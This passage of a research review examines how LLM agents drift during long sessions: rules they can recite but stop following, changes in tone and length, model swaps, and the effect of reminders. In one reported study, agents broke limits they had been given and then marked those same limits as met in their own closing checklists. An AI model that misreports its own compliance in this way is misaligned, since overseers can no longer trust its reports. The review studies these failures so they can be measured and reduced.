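Longer audits can show whether services change in steps or gradually. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and tracked how far each day's answers lay from the average for the whole period.

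Three steps stood out, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the last has a known cause. OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4o" from the May snapshot to the August one, and the step appeared only in GPT-4o.

The step on 3 September appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once. Two competing companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, and the study had pinned Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fixed snapshots. A change in the researchers' own querying software would explain the coincidence better. The study also switched to a new Perplexity model name that day, which hints at such a change. Cen and colleagues leave the cause open. They attribute a different step, in mid-October, partly to their own design, which cut answers off at 128 tokens. More answers from the web-searching version of GPT-4o had begun to hit that limit.

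The steps were small. On 24 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the vote by income, and the next day it still declined but added a sentence on how richer and poorer voters have tended to vote. Between the steps, answers fluctuated from day to day, although the researchers had set the temperature to zero, which should make a model pick its most likely token every time. Gemini 1.0 Pro fluctuated more than Claude 3 Haiku. An auditor who compared only two dates could easily have mistaken one of these fluctuations for an update.

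*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2026) is the longest of these audits. The researchers asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. They also became less certain and more hedged. Hedging is a change of manner, but some of the added caution could be a reasonable response to events, because the questions came from real changes in regulation.

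### When the operator changes the model

Sometimes the company running an agent knowingly replaces the model and keeps everything else. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* tested whether the agent still follows its rules after such a change. It gave the same persona, memories of having resisted pressure, and rules from 12 regulated fields to three open-weight models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

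Each run had three turns. The agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose between several options in a workplace scenario, often under pressure from a manager or a deadline to pick the forbidden one. Finally, the user challenged its choice. A separate model judged both the stated commitment and the decision.

In all 5,760 runs, the agent expressed a strong or absolute commitment to the rules. Its final decision complied in 97.1% of runs with Gemma, 94.5% with DeepSeek and 93.8% with GLM. Swapping Gemma and GLM changed compliance by 3.3 percentage points, and swapping Gemma and DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. Swapping GLM and DeepSeek made no clear difference. Rerunning the same model in a new session changed compliance by at most 0.8 points.

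The differences are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. The confidence interval for the 2.5-point shift starts at 0.1 and is not corrected for the number of comparisons. The intervals are also about as narrow as they would be if all 480 runs per model were independent, but the runs are 96 questions asked five times each. The result about stated commitment is more secure because it did not vary at all, so an operator who checked the new model by asking whether it would follow the rules would have approved every swap.

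The persona and memories also affected the models differently, raising Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but having no clear effect on the other two. Without them, Gemma would have been the least compliant of the three. Telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed and that it should hold to its documented principles made no clear difference for any model.

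## Why does an agent stop following a rule it can still recite?

In the model-swap experiment, every agent promised to follow its rules, and a few per cent then broke them. The same mismatch between what agents say and what they do appears within a single conversation, with no change of model. The best-supported explanation is that the agent can still read the rule, but the current task has more influence on what it writes next. Fading attention to early text probably contributes. There is little evidence so far that agents copy their own earlier lapses.

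### Testing recall and obedience separately

An agent that breaks a rule may no longer be able to recite it, or may still be able to recite it but not apply it. To find out which, researchers copy the session and ask only the copy about the rule, a method called a forked probe. Asking in the original session would remind the agent of the rule and could change the behaviour being studied.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, built a benchmark called StateTrack-Bench. In each conversation, the user sets one lasting rule, such as "answer in exactly three bullet points". Several turns on the same subject follow without mentioning the rule, and some invite long answers that don't fit the rule well. The conversation then splits into two branches. In one, the model is asked to list its active instructions, and in the other it is given the next ordinary task. Neither branch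 contains the other's prompt.

Each case gets two scores. The recall score r is 1 if the model states the rule correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The behaviour score b is 1 if the model obeys the rule in the next task and 0 if it doesn't. Over N cases, the share recalled but not obeyed is

SIC⁺ = (1/N) × Σ 1[r = 1 and b = 0]

The bracket adds 1 for each case that meets both conditions and 0 for every other case. (SIC stands for "state integrity collapse", Zhu and Yuan's name for the gap.)

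In six of ten invented conversations with the bullet-point rule, the model recites the rule and obeys it. In two, it recites the rule but writes four bullet points. In one, it writes three bullet points but cannot state the rule, and in the last it fails at both. SIC⁺ counts the two conversations with recall but no obedience, so it is 2/10, or 20%. Subtracting obedience (70%) from recall (80%) would give only 10%, because the conversation with obedience but no recall would cancel out one of those two.

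Zhu and Yuan ran 125 tests on each of seven models. The share of replies that satisfied both the rule and the current request ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the other five models scored between 90.4% and 98.4%. In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could still state the rule. Gemini produced 47 of the failures, but the share was similar for the other models, at 27 of 32.

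The 88.6% may overstate the gap, because the paper also counts a reply as a failure if it obeys the rule but does the current task badly. In a smaller check of 70 replies, Zhu and Yuan scored obedience and task quality separately. Thirty replies failed the combined standard, but only 13 broke the rule. In this check, agents obeyed the rule without reciting it in ten cases and recited it without obeying it in only three. At least one of the ten was not due to forgetting, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to state the rule. The main test couldn't have found such cases, because it asked for the rule only after a failure.

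The paper says that no model judged itself, but GPT-5.4, which scored 94.4%, was both the main judge and one of the seven models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rescored 200 replies and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94.0% and 91.5% of them. GPT-5.4's apparent leniency towards its own replies was only 1.2 points, which could be chance, so its double role probably had little effect on the results. The scores for each type of rule are harder to trust. GPT-5.4-mini scores 98.4% overall in one table, but its scores for the five types average 89.0%. Some of the scores by type, such as 90.4%, cannot result from 25 yes-or-no verdicts.

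### Is obedience falling over time?

StateTrack-Bench is much better evidence that models can recall a rule without following it than that they follow it less as a conversation continues. Average success was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Three models did slightly better at turn 12 than at turn 3, and only Gemini fell by as much as ten points. Even Gemini failed more than a third of its tests at turn 3, so the length of the conversation probably doesn't explain those failures.

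Rule-following declines somewhat in longer conversations. Zhu and Yuan tested the six models other than Gemini on rules about numbers, format and logic. The models followed the rules in 94.4% of replies at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. The drop from turn 12 to turn 50 amounts to three replies out of 72. All five failures on number rules at turn 50 involved counting something within the reply itself. A model that can recite a word limit correctly can still miscount, which is a problem of skill rather than drift.

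*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, found a more consistent fall in accuracy. This happened even when the user set one rule in the first turn and never changed it. Across this set-up and two others, accuracy fell by at most 12%, and models still did fairly well at turn 50.

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) reports older evidence to the contrary. After receiving 12 facts and rules, then up to 200 turns of irrelevant text, GPT-4o and DeepSeek models retained the facts and rules far better than expected. But the test was small, and it mostly measured recall, because each turn asked for a summary or an answer that depended on the 12 items.

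Agents can also stop obeying rules quickly. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with hard limits, such as a maximum budget, and asked them to improve a proposal over six turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof also asked the models to state the original limits in a separate branch of the conversation. Their answers after the fifth turn were 97.3% accurate on average.

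The measured share of final proposals that departed from limits the model could recite depends heavily on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, it ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the proposals were borderline. Of the proposals Opus faulted, it rated 91% as stretching a limit rather than breaking it. Human raters, whose results are easier to interpret, found an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in one go and 36.6% of those written under repeated pressure.

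Kruthof also scored two models turn by turn. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite departed from a limit in 42.1% of runs at turn 1, 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% at turn 5. Most of this decline came with the first request for changes, while the conversation was still short. GPT-5.4 received the same requests and stayed much steadier.

Five of the models never flagged a departure from a limit in their own closing checklists. Kruthof's judge found 282 cases in which their proposals departed from one. The checklists included the limit in 229 of these cases and marked it as met in 223.

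### Function by function in a coding session

All these tests used chat. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) covers 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. The project's instruction file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", and a program checked each function for it. Without the instruction, none of 1,669 functions contained the comment, so every comment in the other sessions was a response to the rule.

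McMillan designed the study to find out which features of an instruction file matter. The file's length (25 to 500 lines), the rule's place in it, the number of files and a contradictory instruction elsewhere made no detectable difference. There is positive evidence that length and contradiction have no effect, but the rule's place and the number of files could still have effects of up to about six percentage points.

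McMillan had not planned to test for the largest effect and noticed it only in the data. With each further function in a session, the odds that the agent added the comment fell by about 5.6% (an odds ratio of 0.944). Odds are the chance of obeying divided by the chance of not obeying, so an agent that obeys 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. After one further function, the odds are 9 × 0.944 = 8.5, or an 89.5% chance of obeying. After ten, they are 9 × 0.944¹⁰ = 5.06, or 83.5%.

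This smooth curve is an average over tasks that behaved very differently. Three tasks involved many functions:

- When the agent added a login system, there was no overall downward trend (odds ratio 1.005). An agent that started at 90% would still be at about 90% after ten functions.
- When it reorganised a sidebar, the ratio was 0.955, which takes 90% down to 85%.
- When it built an analytics dashboard, the ratio was 0.831, which takes 90% down to 59%.

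The decline was also uneven. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, so the agent may never have properly adopted the rule, rather than drifting away from it. Obedience partly recovered late in the sessions, mainly because agents wrote more pages and layouts, where they followed the rule reliably throughout. Among the dashboard's components, obedience fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth on. Because the kind of function an agent writes changes during a session, the effects of a function's position and its kind are hard to separate.

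### Five ways to drop a format rule

A rule can also fail within one reply. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) borrows the psychological concept of prospective memory, or remembering to do something later. Mittal gave three models a writing task with a format rule, then added a second task, such as a maths problem. A program checked the format. Compliance was between 86% and 89% without the second task and one to twenty percentage points lower with it.

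Mittal read all 187 replies in which the model got the added task right but broke a rule it had followed without that task. The replies fell into five groups.

| What went wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rule lapsed when the subject changed | 55 | The model avoided commas while rewriting a sentence, then used two in a sum |
| Another format replaced the required one | 51 | It gave exactly three bullet points, then listed its working in four more |
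| The required ending came too early | 44 | It ended a rap with "Peace!" as told, then added a summary of an article |
| The rule covered only part of the reply | 19 | It put quotation marks around a speech, but not around the whole reply |
| A required element or length was wrong | 18 | It left out something the rule demanded, or missed a length limit |

In the first four groups (169 cases), the model mostly followed the rule in one part of the reply but not in another. Some of these cases look more like a different reading of the request than like forgetting. If someone asks for a rap that ends with "Peace!" and also for a summary, putting the summary after the rap is fairly sensible. The commas in the sum are a clearer failure, because the rule covered the whole response.

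Rules about what to avoid held up best. All three models kept following a ban on certain words when a maths problem was added, but DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a rule requiring a closing phrase fell by 50 points. Each run had only six prompts per type of rule, so the ranking matters more than the exact sizes of the drops.

### Does attention to the rule fade?

When a language model computes the next token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The more tokens there are, the smaller the average weight. If all tokens had equal weight, a rule of 20 tokens would get 2% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.2% in one of 10,000.

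In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed fading attention to the system prompt as a cause of drift. They let two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, and tested one copy by replacing its partner's message with a probe question. Within eight rounds it followed its own system prompt noticeably less. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, attention to the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed roughly level within a turn. Li and colleagues described this only as a co-occurrence. The models are now old, and the published attention curve comes from a single attention head, one of the many parallel units that compute attention.

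Better causal evidence now exists, though only from small models. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, fed a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and measured how much its internal states still differed. In trained models the difference shrank roughly as t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt, so after ten times as much text, between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the difference remains. Raising the attention to the prompt removed or reversed the decay, which shows that attention was a cause of it in these models. A mild increase also made the model follow instructions better, but it made the model repeat the instruction in its replies.

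This explanation is consistent with correct recall, because how much a model attends to a rule depends on the text it is processing. Each earlier token gets a score for how well it matches the current one, and its weight is proportional to e raised to that score. "List your instructions" matches the rule closely, so the rule gets more weight than it does when the model is processing "Fix the date function".

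Suppose the context holds a rule of 20 tokens and 10,000 other tokens. While the agent works on the date function, all the scores are equal, and the rule gets 0.2% of the attention. Now the recall question raises the scores of the rule's tokens by 7. Each of them then counts e⁷ ≈ 1,100 times as much, and the rule gets 69%. If the other text doubles in length, the rule's share during ordinary work halves to 0.1%, but its share during recall is still 52%. (A real model has many attention heads that behave differently, so this is only a sketch.)

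Correct recall shows that the rule is still in the context and readable, so compaction has not deleted it. Kruthof notes that the recall probe measures whether a rule is available on request, not how much weight it has while the model writes.

Other results suggest that fading attention is not the whole explanation. Flash-Lite's compliance collapsed at turn 2, and even the longest of Kruthof's conversations filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. In McMillan's study, agents wrote about as many functions for the login system as for the dashboard, yet compliance fell sharply in only one of the two.

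### Competition from the current task

Mittal suggests that a demanding task crowds the rule out of the model's internal states. The study did not measure those states, but its results allow a rough test of a simpler explanation, that longer text causes the lapses. Adding a news article to summarise made the prompt about 890 tokens long, while adding one maths problem made it about 140. The replies were equally long in both cases. If length were the cause, the article should have reduced obedience much more. For Llama 3.3 70B, the article lowered obedience by 2.1 points, against 7.0 for the maths problem. For DeepSeek the two effects were about equal, and only o4-mini did clearly worse with the article.

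Kruthof's comparison is cleaner because it holds the number of turns at six. The user either asked for improvements or only wrote "Continue". Asking for improvements lowered adherence to the limits by about a third of a point more, on a scale from 0 to 4. This difference remained after Kruthof adjusted for the length of the proposal, so the content of the requests must have mattered.

Whether this is disobedience is debatable. The user never withdrew the limits, and the system prompt told the model to keep to the brief. However, a user who asks for one more component may well accept a higher cost, and a model could reasonably read the latest message as a change of plan. GPT-5.4 still usually improved the proposal within the limits, at least by Opus's standard. The models' training seems to affect how they settle such conflicts.

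Competition also explains the good recall without further assumptions, because in the recall branch the agent only has to state the rule, with no other task to do.

### Do agents imitate their own lapses?

A language model produces text that fits its context, so one omission could serve as an example for the next. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) similarly proposes that the model relies more and more on its own recent output instead of the original instruction. Li and colleagues observed a related effect in a chatbot that gradually adopted its conversation partner's instructions, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

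*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a conversation in which every reply had to begin with the letter r. In both a standard set-up and one that supplied the rule again, the reply followed the rule at turn 1 but not at turn 4. At turn 10, only the reply from the set-up that supplied the rule again followed it. The paper describes the rule in the standard set-up as "buried" under the model's own replies. A single conversation can't show whether the model copied those replies or had more text to attend to.

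McMillan's data fit poorly with the idea that agents imitate their own earlier output. After the first omission in a session, agents still added the comment to 55.0% of the remaining functions, so one lapse did not usually end compliance. This average could hide some sessions that never recovered. The dashboard components are stronger evidence against imitation. Nearly all the early ones had the comment, so the agent had plenty of correct examples to copy, yet most of the late ones lacked it.

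A direct test would be to make two versions of the same session, one with the comment in every earlier function and one with it in none, and compare what the agent writes next. McMillan did not run this experiment and leaves the mechanism an open question.

### What does restating the rule recover?

Zhu and Yuan tested a procedure that restates the rule at every turn, turns it into a condition that software can check, tests each reply and allows up to two retries. The largest gain they report is 24.4 points, for Gemini at turn 12, where success rose from 54.0% to 78.4%. A plain reminder raised Gemini to only 65.6%, a gain of 11.6 points. The other three models in the comparison started at 88% or more and gained between 1.6 and 4.0 points from the reminder.

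Gemini failed in about a third of cases even when the rule had just been stated. Distance from the rule can't explain those failures, although some may be poor answers to the current request rather than rule violations.

Obedience was 90% to 100% in nearly every condition with Mittal's reminders, but these figures overstate the reminders' effect. The prompts with reminders kept only the format rule from the original request and dropped the writing task, so the models had one task instead of two. In a separate experiment that compared otherwise matching prompts with and without a reminder, the average gain was between 1.7 and 5.8 points, and in some conditions the reminder reduced obedience.

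The content of a reminder seems to matter. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. A correction that named the specific behaviour that had slipped slowed it by 87%. No method stopped the drift. The 87% probably overstates the benefit, because the same judges and questionnaire were used both to measure the drift and to tell the correcting model what to fix.

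Kruthof had the models review the brief after turns 2 and 4. This lowered the rate at which Qwen3-235B broke limits it could still recite from 55.4% to 36.0%, but barely changed the rate for Llama (93.4% to 92.1%). If the models had broken the limits merely because they could no longer access them, reviewing the brief should have helped both.

Automatic reminders can also make models follow outdated rules. Zhu and Yuan tested 35 conversations in which the user had changed or withdrawn a rule. The models followed the old rule once without a reminder, 26 times when the software kept restating the old rule, and never when it restated the current version. An instruction file that nobody updates could cause the same problem in every new session.

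## Why do an agent's length and tone change during a long session?

The length and tone of an agent's replies can change even when no rule is involved. A coding agent that gives short, guarded answers in a fresh chat may write at length in the middle of a project, and talk about its favourite programming language as a colleague would. The largest study of this suggests the change usually appears early, often within a few dozen steps, and then stays about level. It seems to depend more on the kind of text in the context than on how long the agent has been working.

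The study *ContextEcho* used 57 real sessions with Claude Code or OpenAI's coding agent Codex, donated by 29 people. At several points in each session, it used forked probes to ask questions unrelated to the task. One of the five main questions was "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaims personal preferences scores 3, and one that simply names Python and argues for it scores 0.

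Any long text might change a model's answers, so the researchers also asked the same questions after filler text as long as the session text. The drift gap is the average difference between the two scores:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (F − S)

Here n is the number of questions, F is a question's average score after the filler and S is its average score after the session. Suppose five questions score 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 after the filler, and 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 after the session. The differences add up to 5, so the gap is 5/5 = 1.0.

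A positive gap means the model sounds less like a standard assistant. That isn't necessarily a fault, since some users may prefer a colleague with opinions. But a company that tests its agent only in fresh chats will not see the tone its users encounter in long sessions.

### One session, 23 models

The researchers ran 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps, and 17 of them lost at least 0.30 points. The table shows a selection. (The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding the scores.)

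| Model | Score after filler | Score after session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

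The stability of Opus 4.1, which *ContextEcho* treats as a puzzle, seems to come from its low starting point. In the table, it already scored only 0.88 after the filler, so it had little room to fall. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of a stable model because it started high and stayed there.

The gap disappeared for factual questions, such as what seven times eight is, in 21 of the 22 models tested on them. This is weak evidence that knowledge stays intact while manner changes, because the questions were very easy and the judge scored manner, not correctness.

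### An early change that stays level

In a closer look at four Claude models, the gap mostly didn't grow with the number of steps, which suggests that long work doesn't gradually change an agent's manner. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5 and Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.68 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 stayed near zero. At step 1,500, the three models that had changed were at 0.84, 0.80 and 0.60. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.4 points either way, so the differences between them mean little.

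The 57 sessions show the same pattern. On average, the gap was 0.04 points smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. In most runs, the models seem to have received only about 30,000 characters of the session at a time, which could have hidden a slow build-up. But with the full text, the gap still changed by only 0.01 from start to end.

Compaction made no clear difference either. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.02. A summary of a coding session is still text about coding, so this is unsurprising if the kind of text is what matters.

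Replacing a session with an unrelated real one, or shuffling its messages, changed the scores by less than 0.02 points. This is the strongest evidence that the change depends on the kind of text in the context rather than on what happened in the session. Answers after a session scored 0.68 points lower than answers with an empty context, but only 0.17 points lower than answers after plain filler, so most of the drop came from having a long text in the context at all.

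*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that drift levels off. At each turn, the study compared a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, the reference for good behaviour. The measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and rises as they grow further apart. Over conversations of about eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated around a fairly steady level.

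To find that level, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b × D

The line predicts the change in divergence as a + bD, where D is the divergence at the current turn. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the line predicts no change when D is about 20.4 (29.2/1.43). At D = 25, it predicts that divergence will fall by about 6.6. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative b as a force that pulls the model back to its usual level.

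But pure noise would give the same result. If D varies at random around a fixed average, a lower value will tend to follow an unusually high one, and b will be about −1. The fitted values for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B were −0.96 and −1.05. So the data support the claim that drift did not keep growing, but they don't show that anything corrects it. The models were also small or old, and in the more realistic of the two tests they played the customer, not the agent.

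### How much depends on the judge?

Scores for tone are partly subjective. GPT-5 rescored 190 of the answers and gave 61% of them the same score as Sonnet 4.6 had. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was a modest 0.42. However, the two scores were within one point of each other for 94% of the answers, and the average gap was 0.32 with either judge.

Some of the disagreement between the two judges came from small samples. With five answers per context, Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.80 according to Sonnet and −0.20 according to GPT-5. With 125, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.82.

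The average change in tone over all 57 sessions is less certain, and whether there was any change depends on the judge. Sonnet 4.6's estimate was 0.165, but the estimates from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, and their consensus was only 0.037.

The differences between models are easier to trust, because the judges ranked the models in the same order. Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.62, GPT-5.5 had 0.49, Sonnet 5 had 0.16 and Opus 4.8 had 0.04. Newer models are not reliably steadier. When the researchers added some in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of any model, at 1.20, while GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01.

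There is also some evidence that needs no judge. In 600 answers from Sonnet 4.5, the researchers counted features such as paragraph breaks, hedging phrases and length. The answers that the judge had marked as drifted were also longer and had more paragraph breaks. (The hedging count is less independent, since the judge was looking for hedges too.)

### Longer replies and broken formats

The clearest practical problem appeared when the researchers asked for a single shell command with no introduction or formatting. After the coding session, the four Claude models in the main test often broke this rule, and their replies were at least ten times as long as after the filler. Late in the session, the ratio for Sonnet 4.6 was 13.8. The ratios are this large because the correct answer is so short. If the command has 20 characters, a reply 13.8 times as long has 276, or about three sentences. A program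 that runs the reply as a command would still fail.

The effect depended on how much freedom the instruction gave the model. When Sonnet 4.6 had to answer with one word or exact JSON, the length of its reply didn't change. When it had to write one sentence, the reply was slightly shorter after the session than after the filler, and its content shifted towards the session's topic.

A later test with Sonnet 5 used four stricter formats, such as a table with exact column names. After a coding session, 82% of the replies passed. In nearly all the failures, the content was right but the model had put it inside code-block markers that nobody had asked for. The model could clearly do the task, but it formatted the answer as it would in a coding chat.

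One possible reason is that models imitate the style of the text in their context. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found a similar effect in conversations between two models. Claude Haiku's bold type and its way of referring to itself as an AI spread to its partners, while the content of the conversation was less affected. There is better evidence that models imitate style than that agents repeat their own earlier rule violations.

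Imitation can't be the whole explanation. Models from other companies read the same Claude session and changed their tone, but their replies to the shell-command request did not get longer. The session may bring out a habit that the Claude models learned in training, though nobody has tested this directly.

The session text seemed to help with tool calls. *ContextEcho* stopped the session at 25 points and asked three models for the next tool call. Their calls matched the original agent's more closely after they read the Claude session than after they read a GPT session of the same length. The paper suggests that drift is harmful in plain chat but can be useful when an agent continues its work.

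A simpler explanation is that the Claude session was about the task at hand and the GPT session wasn't. For Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 0.32 when the earlier work was the same type as the next step and 0.02 when it wasn't, so the test mostly shows that relevant context helps. The calculation also left out cases in which a model produced no usable tool call. When the researchers counted these as failures, the gain was clearly above chance for only one of the three models.

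### Can a short reminder restore the old manner?

The researchers inserted a message of about 80 tokens just before the question. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed one example of a request answered with a bare shell command. With this message, nearly all the models scored close to 3, and Sonnet 4.5 showed no decline over the next 20 turns.

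This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model reads in the message that it has no preferences and then answers questions about its preferences. The message also does more than undo the change, since it gave Opus 4.1 a manner that the model had not shown in either condition. It scored 2.77 with the message, compared with 0.93 after the session and 0.88 after the filler.

Each half of the message fixed only the problem it addressed. The reminder alone raised the tone scores to about 3, but the models kept the shell-command format only about 30% of the time. With the example alone, they kept the format about 95% of the time, but their tone didn't change.

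A placebo test with Sonnet 5, using an exchange structured like the reminder that didn't mention being an assistant, suggests the same. On the four strict formats, 82.1% of replies passed with no message, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the placebo. After another 100 messages, most of the benefit had gone. For tone, the reminder did much better than the best placebo, by 0.91 points.

Any recent, tidy exchange seems to reset an agent's formatting for a while, whereas its tone depends on the message's content. The position of the identity text also matters a little. Four Claude models scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher when the identity reminder and example came in a recent user message than when the identity text was in the system prompt.

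### Does the "assistant axis" contradict this?

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of three open-weight models and found that coding conversations kept them in their usual role. *ContextEcho* describes its result as the opposite, but the two studies measured different things.

To build their measure, Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations over the roles the model had fully adopted and subtracted this average from the activations of its default behaviour. The result is a direction, v, pointing towards "ordinary assistant". The model's position on the axis at any moment is the projection of its current activations h onto v, written ⟨h, v⟩. A low value means the model is acting more like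 another character.

They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models drifted only slightly when they helped with code or writing, but much further when a user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position depended mainly on the latest user message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation.

That helps to reconcile the two studies. The questions in the coding conversations keep the models in the assistant role, while the probes in *ContextEcho* interrupt the coding to ask the model about itself. An agent could keep its usual manner while fixing a bug and still answer a question about itself differently afterwards.

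*ContextEcho* tested the connection more directly by pushing Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the axis after a coding session. The model's activations moved as intended, but its answers did not become more assistant-like, and their scores fell slightly. This suggests that the axis and the 0-to-3 score are not interchangeable. It doesn't show that the axis is irrelevant to tone, because the experiment adjusted only one layer of one model. Both studies included Llama 3.3 70B, and neither found that it drifted much in coding.

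The axis also provides some evidence that manner and skill can be changed separately. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position, τ, and corrected the activations whenever the model fell below it:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the model's position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the position rises to 5. If the position is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. With well-chosen settings, this method cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. It requires access to the model's activations, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

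### Do replies grow turn by turn?

Outside coding, the evidence on length is mixed. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) split a question across several turns and found that models' answers shrank from 86 characters on the first attempt to 57 on the tenth. It contrasts this with *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), where answers grew as the conversation went on. But even the tenth answers were much longer than the 18 characters models used when they got the whole question at once. The extra length appeared on the first attempt, much like the early change in the coding sessions.

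Long replies may also cause mistakes in later turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* suggests that they contain more assumptions, which then confuse the model. This is a hypothesis, since harder conversations could produce both longer replies and more mistakes.

An agent's style sometimes changes because the instruction that set it is no longer in the context. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) describes a model that was told to write in a particular style and had a context of only 8,192 tokens. When the context was full, the software dropped the oldest text. At turn 36 it dropped the style instruction, and the model stopped writing in that style. Repeating the instruction kept the style but filled the context by turn 23.

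An agent can also become wordier while the length instruction is still in place. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) analysed all 17,930 turns from a randomised trial in which GPT-4o helped people to reflect on their careers. The agent wrote 3.8 sentences per turn in the first stage, when its system prompt included an instruction to avoid long responses, and 2.3 in the second, when the prompt set a limit of one or two sentences.

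The explicit limit probably helped, but the rest of the prompt also changed, and so did the participant pool, from students to a national online sample.

Even with the explicit two-sentence limit, the agent wrote more as sessions went on. Early in a session, 82% of its replies stayed within the limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62% did. This is one of the few direct signs of gradual drift in verbosity with real users. But the length of the session may not have caused it. The average session had about 15 agent turns, so the later figure comes only from longer sessions. The agent also exceeded the limit most in an activity that required three concrete plans with four details each, which is hard to discuss in two sentences.

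Instructions about tone worked less well than the length limit. The second prompt told the agent not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions. It still praised or reassured people in 52% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%, compared with 1.1% under the first prompt, which didn't ask for challenges. An operator who saw this agent flatter a user late in a session might suspect drift, even though the agent had never followed the instruction.

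Nepal and colleagues recommend replacing such instructions with ones that can be counted, such as at most one phrase of praise per reply. They haven't tested the new wording, and it may not work reliably. Their first prompt already included a countable instruction, to ask only one question at a time, but the agent still asked for several answers at once in 39% of its turns.

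## Why does an agent think less or act sooner as its context grows?

A model often reasons less about a problem when unrelated text comes before it. In the most detailed tests, which used single questions, models took almost as long as usual to find a first answer but then checked it much less. For working agents, the evidence comes mostly from engineers, who report that some models also hurry because they estimate that their context is nearly full.

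### The same problem in four settings

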